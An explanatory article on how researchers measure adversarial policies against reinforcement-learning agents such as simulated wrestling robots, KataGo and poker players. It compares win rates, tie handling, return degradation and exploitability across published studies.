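# Measuring adversarial attacks on game-playing and robotic agents: exploitability and victim performance

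## Victims, attackers and the games in which they are tested

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Agents trained this way play Go far better than human professionals, and simulated robots have learned to run, kick and wrestle. Some of these agents still fail against an opponent trained solely to make them fail. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this for simulated humanoid robots, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed it for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Such an opponent follows an *adversarial policy*. It targets one particular agent, the *victim*, and makes only legal moves in the environment they share.

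### Policies, returns and self-play

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In the agents at issue here a neural network usually supplies the rule, by giving a probability to each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards that an agent collects in an episode, that is, in one game or one bout. Many researchers discount later rewards. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, define the return of agent $i$ as

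$$R^i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r^i_t$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.995 in their experiments. At that rate a prize that arrives at step 500 counts for about 8 per cent of its face value, so an agent has reason to win early.

Agents learning a competitive game usually train by self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve along with it. When Bansal and colleagues paired each robot with the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. Drawing random older versions worked much better. KataGo also learns by self-play. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, a tree search uses this output to look ahead, and the network then learns to imitate the search.

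Self-play does not guarantee a robust player. Idealised forms of it converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium policy. But practical self-play ends after finite training, and it may fail to converge at all when policies form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have already found most of the easy-to-find exploits. The rest could be hard to find, so searching for them requires a dedicated method.

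### How a fixed victim becomes part of the environment

The standard model of two agents in a shared environment is the two-player Markov game, which dates to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions for each player, $A_\alpha$ for the attacker's agent and $A_\nu$ for the victim. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after both players act, and each player has a reward function, $R_\alpha$ or $R_\nu$. A turn-based game such as Go fits the model if the waiting player's only action is to do nothing. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$.

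While both players learn, each of them faces a moving target. That difficulty goes away once the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ stops changing. Consider a single time step:

1. The attacker's agent picks an action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$.
2. The victim draws its own action $a_\nu$ from the probabilities $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$.
3. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$.

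The attacker has no say over the victim's draw, which follows the same probabilities every time the game is in state $s$, just as a roll of the dice would. Averaging over the draw gives a transition function in which the victim no longer appears as a player:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

(For robots, whose actions are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) The attacker's reward absorbs the victim's action in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of single-agent reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues train the attacker in it with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

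In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a fixed victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. The attacker then faces a single-agent choice among three actions. Paper scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 on average, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response to this victim, though it would be a poor choice against a victim that favours scissors. Similarly, in any Markov game, an optimal policy for the reduced problem is a best response to the fixed victim, but training may stop at a worse policy.

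The change takes a few lines of code. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* wraps the two-player environment in a small program that takes the attacker's action, queries the victim's network for its action, passes both to the game and returns only the attacker's observation and reward. Because $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's hidden policy as well as the rules of the game, the attacker cannot derive it from the rules alone and has to learn by playing.

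The reduction requires the victim to stay fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that makers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, add that a manufacturer of drones or legged robots may go months or even years between updates.

Many of the robot victims use LSTM networks, which carry information from one step to the next, so their actions depend on more than the current position of the bodies. Strictly, the state $s$ should also include this memory, which the attacker cannot see. Ma and colleagues prove a version of the reduction for a team of attacking agents that see only part of the scene. The fixed victims again become part of the environment, but the attacker still has a multi-agent problem because several cooperating agents are learning at once.

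### What the attacker controls and what it can see

A threat model specifies what the attacker controls, what it can see of the victim and what limits it faces. In Gleave and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls only the opponent. It can influence what the victim observes only by moving its body or, in Go, by placing stones. They chose this model for its realism. For example, another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

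Most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could directly alter the victim's input, such as the pixels it sees. The change is typically too small to notice, and the attack needs no second agent. In an example from Safe RL Team, a simulated robot called Hopper collects a reward of 3104 when undisturbed and 171 when an attacker perturbs its observations. This drop doesn't show what a legal opponent could do, because no player can alter another player's observations. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to an attack on Go programs that adds two chosen moves to the board. They argue that an attacker who can force moves on the other side could simply make it resign.

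An attacker may also take over, or merely disturb, an agent on the victim's own side. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a formulation that covers this case. The attacker controls another agent, whose relation to the victim may be cooperative, competitive or mixed. Control can be partial, as when a hijacking meets resistance, so that the agent still follows its original policy at some time steps. The attack makes the interaction zero-sum, whatever the agents' original relation, because the attacker aims to minimize the victim's return. However, the experiments use wrestling robots and a small poker game, both contests between opponents, so they give little evidence about real teams.

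Attackers also differ in how closely they can inspect the victim. With *black-box* access, an attacker can play against the victim and watch its actions. *Grey-box* access, as Wang and colleagues define it, also lets the attacker run the victim's network on any input, but not see its weights, the numbers set by training. With *white-box* access, the attacker can see the weights and the network's internal activations. Grey-box access is valuable in Go because the attacker searches ahead, and at each of the victim's turns in the search tree it can run the victim's network instead of guessing the reply.

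The label describes the access an attack uses, which may be less than the access available. Bansal and colleagues published the weights of their robots, but Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers using only the robots' sampled actions. KataGo is open source, but Wang and colleagues started their adversary from a random network because their threat model ruled out copying the victim's weights. They also tested the finished attack on other Go programs that were not used in its training, which they regard as an extreme form of black-box attack.

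### The test environments

The game partly determines what an evaluation can establish. In a zero-sum game, an attacker that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's, and an optimal player is guaranteed a minimum average result against any opponent. In a cooperative activity such as driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable, which is why Gleave and colleagues used only zero-sum games. Ties affect how results are counted, because a victim that fails to win has not necessarily lost. If a computer can calculate an exact best response to the victim, the victim's worst case is known; otherwise, evaluators have to estimate it.

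| Environment | Zero-sum? | Ties? | Exact best response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend, You Shall Not Pass | By outcome, but not in the original rewards | No, if failure to score or cross counts as a loss | No |
| Sumo Humans, Sumo Ants | By outcome, but not in the original rewards | Yes | No |
| RoboSumo | By outcome, but not in the original rewards | Yes | No |
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | No, one team shares a reward | No, a time-out is a defeat | No |
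| Particle environments | Depends on the task | Usually a running score, with no winner | No |
| Kuhn poker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leduc poker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go with a komi of 6.5 | Yes | No | Only in principle |

Bansal and colleagues built their contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents control either a humanoid body with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The Sumo games put two humanoids or two ants in a round arena. The original rewards do not add up to zero, although researchers usually call all of these games zero-sum. Both sides lose 1000 points for a draw in Sumo, and a goalkeeper who makes a save earns 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end.

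The win conditions also differ between papers. Under the original rewards for You Shall Not Pass, a blocker who stops the runner gets 1000 points if still standing and 0 if on the ground. Gleave and colleagues count every failure of the runner as a win for the blocker, and their adversary in this game never stands up. In Sumo, Bansal and colleagues declare a tie if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. Gleave and colleagues award the bout to the player still standing, so an attack can succeed without physical contact. They also describe any bout that reaches the time limit as a draw, although their own win conditions for Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass award such a bout to the goalkeeper or the blocker. These changes are defensible, but win rates measured under different rules are not directly comparable.

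*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced RoboSumo, a similar wrestling game with three kinds of many-legged body, called Ant, Bug and Spider. An agent wins if, within 500 steps, it pushes its opponent out of the ring or makes the opponent's body touch the ground. The winner gains 2000 points and the loser loses 2000, while in a draw each agent loses 1000. The designers added mass to Ant and Spider until the three types won about equally often, so a one-sided defeat is more likely due to the policy than the body.

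*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) tests cooperation in small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit in one army has its own agent, which sees only what lies within a fixed radius. The enemy army follows the game's hand-written scripts. Since this makes it part of the environment, an attacker has to act through a teammate or through the agents' observations. An agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one, which limits how well the others could notice that a teammate has left the fight. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) still uses the benchmark, with battles ranging from 5 against 5 to 10 against 11.

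The particle environments are much simpler: dots move on a plane among landmarks. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes the usual set. In cooperative navigation, all agents share a reward for covering the landmarks. In predator-prey, several slow agents chase a faster one, and each collision rewards the predators and penalises the prey. In keep-away, both sides earn reward by getting close to the same landmark, so one side can gain without the other losing. *MAVIPER* (2022) stops each episode after 25 steps and scores predator-prey by the number of collisions. Ma and colleagues run their attacks in predator-prey and the related World Communication task, and treat the contest between the two teams as zero-sum.

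Small poker games are much simpler than these, and a computer can solve them. Kuhn poker has a deck of three cards. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts twelve information sets, six per player. An information set is a situation as it looks to a player who cannot see the other's card. With two choices at each, a player has only 2⁶ = 64 deterministic plans, and for any fixed opponent at least one of them is a best response. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, could therefore recompute best responses at every iteration of their training method. Leduc poker is larger, with six cards, a shared card and a second round of betting, but a computer can still solve it. Unlike in Kuhn poker, players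 can hold equal hands and split the pot.

Go is also finite, so a best response exists, but the game has around 10¹⁷² possible states and nobody can compute it. Wang and colleagues set the komi, White's compensation for moving second, at 6.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. Their rules score the board automatically once both players pass, without the discussion of dead stones that ends a game between humans. One of their attacks depends on this because it gets KataGo to pass too early. KataGo's training had included these rules, and the experimenters had configured it to play by them.

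### What an evaluation can ask

In any of these environments, one can ask how badly the victim did, how badly it could do, and what the attacker needed. To answer the first question, one plays the victim with and without the attack and compares the results. The second depends on the best response, which the attacker may not have found. A trained adversary that beats the victim proves that the victim can do at least that badly, but doesn't show how much worse it could do. The comparison must also include what the attacker needed because, as Wang and colleagues point out, one could also beat KataGo by training KataGo itself for longer, or by letting it search deeper during play. They therefore report the adversary's training and playing time alongside its win rate.

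## Measuring the victim's losses: win rate and return

To compare a victim's results with and without an attack, researchers must summarize each set of games as a number. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which attack appears stronger.

### Wins, ties and returns

Suppose an attacker plays $N$ games against a victim, winning $W$ and tying $D$. The attacker's *win rate* is $W/N$, the fraction of games the victim lost. Its *win-plus-tie rate*, or non-loss rate, is $(W+D)/N$, the fraction of games the victim did not win. This equals one minus the victim's win rate.

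Papers define *attack success rate* differently. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, use it for the attacker's win rate. *RAT* (2024) counts an attack on a robot as successful if the object in the task ends up within a set distance of a target. If the victim dropped the object somewhere else, it would fail its own task, but the attack would not count as successful.

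Many robot tasks have no opponent and nothing to win. The usual measure there is the victim's mean return under attack, $J_{\text{att}}$, which the evaluator compares with its mean return without the attack, $J_0$:

$$\text{absolute degradation} = J_0 - J_{\text{att}}, \qquad \text{relative degradation} = \frac{J_0 - J_{\text{att}}}{J_0}$$

Both formulas also work with the victim's win rate in place of its return. In a two-player game, however, the victim still needs an opponent when there is no attack, so the result depends on the choice of normal opponent.

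Relative degradation is meaningful only if the return scale has a zero that isn't arbitrary. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, a hopping robot that earns its reward by crossing a distant line has an average return of 0.95 without an attack and −0.05 under the strongest attack, a fall of 105 per cent. Adding a constant to every episode's return would change that percentage without changing the robot's behaviour.

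Because win rates are already percentages, a fall in percentage points can be mistaken for a relative fall. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns attacks on teams, gives a fall in win rate from 98.7 to 39.4 per cent as "59.3%", which is the fall in percentage points. The relative fall is 60.1 per cent. The two figures are close only because the team won nearly every game before the attack. For a team that started at 50 per cent, a fall of 30 points would be a relative fall of 60 per cent.

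The following invented results, for 100 games per row, show how much can hang on the choice of measure.

| Victim | Opponent | Attacker wins | Ties | Victim wins | Fall in victim's wins | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 10 | 0 | 90 | – | – |
| 1 | Attack A | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 44% |
| 1 | Attack B | 20 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 22% |
| 2 | Normal | 50 | 20 | 30 | – | – |
| 2 | Attack A | 60 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 17% |
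| 2 | Attack B | 30 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Attack A wins twice as many games against victim 2 as attack B does, but B has the higher win-plus-tie rate (90 per cent, compared with 75 for A) because most of its games end in ties. Averaged over the two victims, A causes the larger absolute fall in the victim's win rate (22.5 percentage points, compared with 20 for B), while B causes the larger relative fall (44 per cent, compared with 31 for A).

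Mean return also requires choosing a value for a tie. If a win is worth 1 to the victim, a loss −1 and a tie 0, victim 2 averages −0.20 against its normal opponent, −0.35 against A and −0.20 against B, so B appears to do no harm. If a tie is instead worth −1, the averages are −0.40, −0.50 and −0.80, and B is much more harmful than A. The right value depends on how bad a tie is for whoever relies on the victim.

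### The first win-rate experiment

Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven of the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released: three kickers, one runner, three humanoid wrestlers and four ant wrestlers. These victims had trained through self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, for 20 million time steps each. The five runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a training run. An adversary received a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

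For each victim, the experimenters then played the best of the five adversaries for 1,000 games. Their learning curves show the median, highest and lowest of the five runs, but the final win rates come from the best run alone. This is reasonable for measuring how badly a victim can lose, since a real attacker would also keep its best run, but it overstates what a single training run typically achieves.

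In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 per cent of its games against the runner, while the normal opponent won 47 per cent. (Gleave and colleagues elsewhere give 87 and 48 per cent for the same pairings.) In Kick and Defend, the adversaries also beat most of the kickers more often than a trained goalkeeper did.

Results in Sumo Humans were mixed. An adversary that falls loses at once in this game, so it cannot win from the ground as it does in the other two. It learned instead to kneel stably in the centre of the ring. Victim 1 fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Victims 2 and 3 did better. The adversaries trained against them won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best pretrained opponents did.

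The attack was weak in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary's joint positions make up only 15 numbers in the victim's observations, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans, which leaves less room to mislead the victim. The comparison supports the idea but can't establish it, because the two bodies differ in other ways. For example, a four-legged body is presumably harder to topple. Gleave and colleagues had also tuned their training settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, though the same settings worked well in You Shall Not Pass without further tuning.

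### What the baselines rule out

An adversary's win rate of 86 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often other opponents beat the same victim. Gleave and colleagues used three baselines: the pretrained opponents, a policy that takes random actions, and a lifeless policy that applies no force to its joints.

The pretrained opponents show how often the victim loses in ordinary play, so they help separate the attack's effect from losses that would have happened anyway. An ordinary blocker stops the runner in nearly half of all games, and the attack raises that rate by 39 percentage points. Wrestlers 2 and 3, however, lost more often to a pretrained opponent than to the attack.

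The lifeless policy tests whether the victim loses even when its opponent does nothing. In You Shall Not Pass it won less than 1 per cent of games, so a limp body in the runner's way rarely stops it. The adversary never stands up either, so its success must depend on how it places and moves its body on the ground. In Kick and Defend, the lifeless and random policies won between 30 and 50 per cent of games, because the goalkeeper gets credit for every shot that misses. A goalkeeper's win rate of 60 per cent would therefore be much less impressive than if these policies never won.

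An opponent that acts at random tests whether the victim fails against anything unfamiliar. No victim had trained against such an opponent, yet it also won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the Sumo games. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the victims can handle strange observations that nobody has optimised to mislead them. The result in You Shall Not Pass supports this well, but the result in Sumo Humans is weaker evidence because a humanoid that moves at random will probably fall over and lose whatever the victim does. None of the three baselines shows how the adversary wins. Gleave and colleagues studied that separately, using victims that could not see the adversary.

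### Attacks that play for a tie

A negative reward for ties gives an adversary no reason to prefer a tie to a loss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed this by training the adversary to maximise the difference between the two players' expected returns:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \left( V^\alpha - V^\nu \right)$$

Here $V^\alpha$ is the adversary's expected return and $V^\nu$ is the victim's. In a zero-sum game, $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$, so the difference is $2V^\alpha$, and maximizing it gives the same policy as maximizing $V^\alpha$ alone. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this. The two objectives can have different best policies when the players' rewards do not sum to zero.

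A tie in Sumo is one such case, because both players lose points. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −1 to each player. The difference in returns is then 2 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. A tie is now better than a loss, so an adversary that cannot win has good reason to aim for a tie.

In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues' adversary rarely won, but it learned to jump to the ground without touching the victim, which counts as a tie under the original rules. Its win-plus-tie rate reached about 88 per cent. Gleave and colleagues adopted a rule that awards the bout to the player still standing, so the same jump would have given the victim the win.

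The new objective made the largest difference in StarCraft II, where players collect many rewards during a game and one side's gain barely affects the other's. Guo and colleagues' attack won 98 per cent of games there, compared with 31 per cent for their re-run of the 2019 attack. Their method assumes that the attacker can see the victim's rewards during the game. They consider this realistic because players can see statistics such as enemies killed or resources collected.

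Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, kept this objective but added a second network, the imitator, which learns to copy the victim from recorded games. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction as part of its input. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to play well against the adversary, so the adversary trains to anticipate a stronger opponent.

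Bui and colleagues report the win rate and the win-plus-tie rate side by side, each from 1,000 games. Their results for the two Sumo games are below.

| Opponent of the original victim | Sumo Ants: wins | Sumo Ants: wins plus ties | Sumo Humans: wins | Sumo Humans: wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained opponent | 39% | 56% | 7% | 7% |
| 2019 attack, re-run | 10% | 41% | 22% | 61% |
| Attack of Guo and colleagues, re-run | 2% | 81% | 36% | 77% |
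| Imitation attack | 2% | 81% | 73% | 88% |
| Enhanced imitation attack | 3% | 80% | 72% | 87% |

Sumo Ants shows a real reversal like the one in the invented example. The pretrained opponent wins far more games than any attack, but the victim wins 44 per cent of its games against that opponent and only 19 per cent against the attack of Guo and colleagues. The victim hardly ever loses to that attack, so most of those games are ties. This result is a serious failure for someone who needs the victim to win, but the attack has achieved very little if a tie is harmless.

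You also can't tell from the number of ties which agent caused them. Guo and colleagues describe an adversary that jumps to the ground on purpose, and Bui and colleagues point out that the victim can also easily get a draw by jumping down without touching its opponent.

In Sumo Humans, the 2019 attack scores 22 per cent when only wins count and 61 per cent when ties are included. If Bui and colleagues kept the original tie rule here, as their account of Sumo Ants suggests, some of those ties are games in which the victim fell over untouched. Gleave and colleagues would have counted these as wins for the adversary, so under their rule the attack could score anywhere from 22 to 61 per cent. Bui and colleagues do not report how many ties were of this kind. This difference in rules may explain part of the gap between 22 per cent and the original results of 88, 62 and 45 per cent.

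### A record below an earlier result

Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier attacks explore too little. An adversary that gets a reward only at the end of the game may settle on the first trick that works fairly well. Their method, IMAP, adds a bonus for exploration to the attacker's usual objective:

$$J^{\text{IMAP}} = J^{\text{AP}} + \tau_k J_I$$

$J^{\text{AP}}$ measures the success of the attack, $J_I$ is the bonus, and $\tau_k$ is the bonus's weight in training round $k$. Of the four kinds of bonus tested, the one used in the two-player games rewards the adversary for reaching situations unlike any in its earlier training games and for drawing the victim into such situations. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks when the attack does worse than in the previous round, so that exploration does not take priority over the attack's success.

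Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 83.91 per cent in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 59.64 per cent for their own re-run of the 2019 attack, and call their result the state of the art. In Kick and Defend, the rates were 56.96 and 47.02 per cent. But Gleave and colleagues had already reported 86 per cent for You Shall Not Pass, a figure Zheng and colleagues do not discuss.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues also fell short of the original result when they re-ran the 2019 attack for *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They were comparing it with their own attack, in which a language model writes and revises the adversary's reward function. The table gives the percentage of You Shall Not Pass games that the blocker won, rounded to whole numbers.

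| Results from | Normal opponent | 2019 attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 47% | 86% | – |
| Guo and colleagues | 40% | 52% | 74% |
| Bui and colleagues | 38% | 56% | 67% |
| Zheng and colleagues | – | 60% | 84% |
| Jiang and colleagues | – | 51% | 85% |

Four groups re-ran the attack and got between 51 and 60 per cent, so this is unlikely to be one group's mistake. Different victims could explain it, but the groups probably attacked the same network, because Bansal and colleagues released only one trained runner for this game. Zheng and colleagues do not identify theirs. Even without an attack, the results differed. The normal opponent won 47 per cent of games for Gleave and colleagues and 38 per cent for Bui and colleagues. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The version of the simulator or the game's settings may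 have changed.

The scoring looks the same, since both Zheng and colleagues and Gleave and colleagues give the blocker every game in which the runner fails to cross the line. The time limits may differ, which would matter because a shorter limit favours the blocker. Zheng and colleagues allow the runner 500 steps, while Gleave and colleagues mention a limit without giving its length.

Differences in random seeds may explain much of the gap. Gleave and colleagues' 86 per cent comes from the best of five runs, whereas Guo and colleagues plot averages. Zheng and colleagues do not state how many runs produced their 83.91 per cent, or whether it is an average or the best, but they note that an attacker can train several adversaries with different seeds and use the best one. Too little training is a less likely cause, at least for Guo and colleagues, whose curves run to about 35 million steps instead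 of 20 million. Their re-run may still have used less suitable training settings.

The papers do not establish which of these differences mattered. Zheng and colleagues showed that IMAP beat their own re-run of the 2019 attack by 24 points under their conditions, but not that it beats the original adversary. Nobody appears to have tested IMAP and the original adversary against the same runner in the same set-up.

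Their comparison also omits the attack of Guo and colleagues because it is equivalent to the 2019 attack in zero-sum games. That holds in theory, but Guo and colleagues measured 74 per cent for their attack in this same game and 52 per cent for the 2019 attack. Jiang and colleagues found almost the same gap, 74 per cent against 51. IMAP's advantage over a baseline of 74 per cent would be about 10 points.

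### Falls in return without an opponent

Zheng and colleagues also attacked robots in tasks with no opponent, by adding small, bounded changes to what the robots observe. The table shows the reward degradation in victims trained with WocaR, a method that estimates the worst return an attacker could cause and tries to raise it. The figures are mean returns over 300 episodes, and SA-RL is an earlier attack of the same type.

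| Task | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | Best IMAP variant | Absolute fall (IMAP) | Relative fall (IMAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3616 | 3633 | 1850 | 1646 | 1970 | 54% |
| Walker | 4156 | 4244 | 2871 | 2740 | 1416 | 34% |
| HalfCheetah | 6032 | 5969 | 4257 | 3734 | 2298 | 38% |

Zheng and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction of 34 to 54 per cent across four tasks, but they report results for WocaR victims on only the three shown here. Random noise of the same size does almost no harm, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the losses. The older attack already achieved much of the reduction, lowering returns by 49, 31 and 29 per cent. The comparison also favours IMAP because each of its figures is the best of four variants.

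Hopper has the largest relative degradation and HalfCheetah the largest absolute degradation. Either ranking is weak evidence of which robot is more fragile, because the tasks award points at different rates. Comparisons within one task are safer, though the measures can still disagree. For two other Hopper victims, return fell from 2559 to 639 with the ATLA defence and from 3705 to 1282 with the SA defence. The SA victim lost more points (2423 against 1920) but a smaller share of its return (65 per cent against 75), and it earned twice as much under attack. Anyone choosing between the two would want to see the returns themselves.

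A mean can also hide large differences between episodes. The standard deviation of HalfCheetah's returns rose from 68 without an attack to 1512 under attack, so some episodes probably went almost normally while others failed badly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports the standard deviation and the interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes per attack. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes it less sensitive to a few extreme episodes, but under attack those may be the ones that matter. If a robot earned 3600 in four episodes out of five and nothing in the fifth, its mean return would be 2880, but its interquartile mean would still be 3600, the same as if the attack had never worked.

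## Exploitability: the victim's loss against the best possible opponent

A low win rate for an attack may mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker was poorly trained. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, re-runs of the 2019 attack won far less often than the original, probably against the same runner. Exploitability does not depend on the quality of a particular attack. It is the amount by which a victim falls short of perfect play when it faces the best possible opponent.

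### Best response and game value

Let $u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's average payoff when it follows policy $\pi_\nu$ and its opponent follows $\pi_\alpha$. A best response is an opponent policy that earns as much as any policy can against this victim. In a two-player zero-sum game, it also leaves the victim with as little as possible:

$$b(\pi_\nu) \in \arg\min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

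A victim may have several best responses, but in a zero-sum game they all leave it with the same payoff.

That payoff can be low even if the victim plays perfectly, because some games favour one side. The benchmark is the game value, the most that a player in the victim's position can guarantee itself on average:

$$v_\nu = \max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. In Kuhn poker it is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the player who acts first, so even a perfect player in that seat loses about one chip every 18 hands.

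Kovařík and Lisý (2015), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define the exploitability of one player's strategy as the gap between the two quantities:

$$\text{expl}(\pi_\nu) = v_\nu - \min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

This gap is never negative. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when both have an exploitability of zero.

The earlier rock-paper-scissors victim, which plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, loses 0.25 per game to its best response, paper. Its exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. A victim that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, and one that chooses uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0.

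### Scoring an attack by the share it recovers

The 0.25 is a property of the victim and does not depend on whether anyone attacks it. An attack needs a separate score for the share of the possible loss it causes. Suppose an attacker plays paper half the time and chooses uniformly at random otherwise. It wins an average of 0.25 per game when it deliberately plays paper and an average of zero when it chooses at random. Its overall average is 0.125 per game, half of the maximum.

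In general, the share is

$$\frac{v_\nu - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)}{v_\nu - \min_{\pi} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi)}$$

where $\pi_\alpha$ is the attack and the minimum runs over all opponent policies $\pi$.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, use a simpler version they call the best-response fraction. They built a poker agent that uses the record of earlier hands to adapt to its opponent's habits, then tested it against simple hand-written players with known flaws. The fraction is $R/R_{\text{BR}}$, where $R$ is the agent's average winnings per hand and $R_{\text{BR}}$ is what a best response would win. The formula doesn't need the game value because the agent plays equally often in each seat, which cancels any seat's advantage.

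As training went on, the agent's average winnings against Kuhn poker players it had not trained against stayed almost flat, while its average best-response fraction rose. A small gain in chips against a player who loses little even to a best response barely changes the average winnings, but it can raise the fraction a lot.

This sensitivity becomes a problem when the victim is close to optimal. One of the Kuhn players loses only 0.001 chips per hand to a best response, and Murgoci and colleagues give no fraction for that player because it would be mostly noise. Even an accurate fraction of 90 per cent would mean very little in this case, so a fraction is best read alongside $R_{\text{BR}}$. The fraction can also fall below zero, because an attacker may lose to its victim, although Murgoci and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1.

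Attackers are often highly exploitable themselves. The rock-paper-scissors attacker above plays paper two thirds of the time, so an opponent that always played scissors would win 0.5 per game against it, which is twice the victim's exploitability. This would matter if the victim could adapt, but it doesn't weaken the attack on a fixed victim, which will never switch to scissors.

### NashConv and its rival conventions

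A poker agent must play both seats, and it may be weaker in one of them. NashConv combines the seats. For a joint policy $\pi$, which specifies how every player acts, let $b_i$ be player $i$'s best response to the others, whose policies are $\pi_{-i}$. Then

$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi), \qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how much player $i$ could gain by switching to a best response while the other players keep their strategies. To evaluate a single agent, researchers have it play every player's role.

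The best response to the "maniac", one of Murgoci and colleagues' flawed Kuhn players, is simple enough to work out by hand. The maniac always bets with a jack or a king and checks (declines to bet) with a queen. It calls any bet with a queen or a king, and folds a jack. The best response is to choose the most profitable action for each card the responder might hold. For example, if the responder holds a queen and the maniac bets, the maniac is equally likely to have a jack or a king. Calling wins or loses two chips, for an average of 0, whereas folding always loses one, so the responder should call.

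| Responder's card | Responder's average result if the maniac acts first | If the maniac acts second |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | 0 | 0 |
| King | +2 | +1.5 |
| Average over cards | +1/3 | +1/6 |

The maniac loses twice as much in the first seat as in the second, but part of the difference arises because the game favors the second seat. Subtracting the worst-case payoffs from the game values gives one-sided exploitabilities of −1/18 + 1/3 = 5/18 in the first seat and 1/18 + 1/6 = 4/18 in the second, so the maniac plays almost equally badly in both. Its NashConv is the sum of the two exploitabilities, 1/2.

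The sum comes out the same without the game values, because the two players' values cancel in a zero-sum game. The payoffs $u_i(\pi)$ also add up to zero, which leaves

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = u_1(b_1, \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b_2) = -\big[\,u_2(b_1, \pi_2) + u_1(\pi_1, b_2)\,\big]$$

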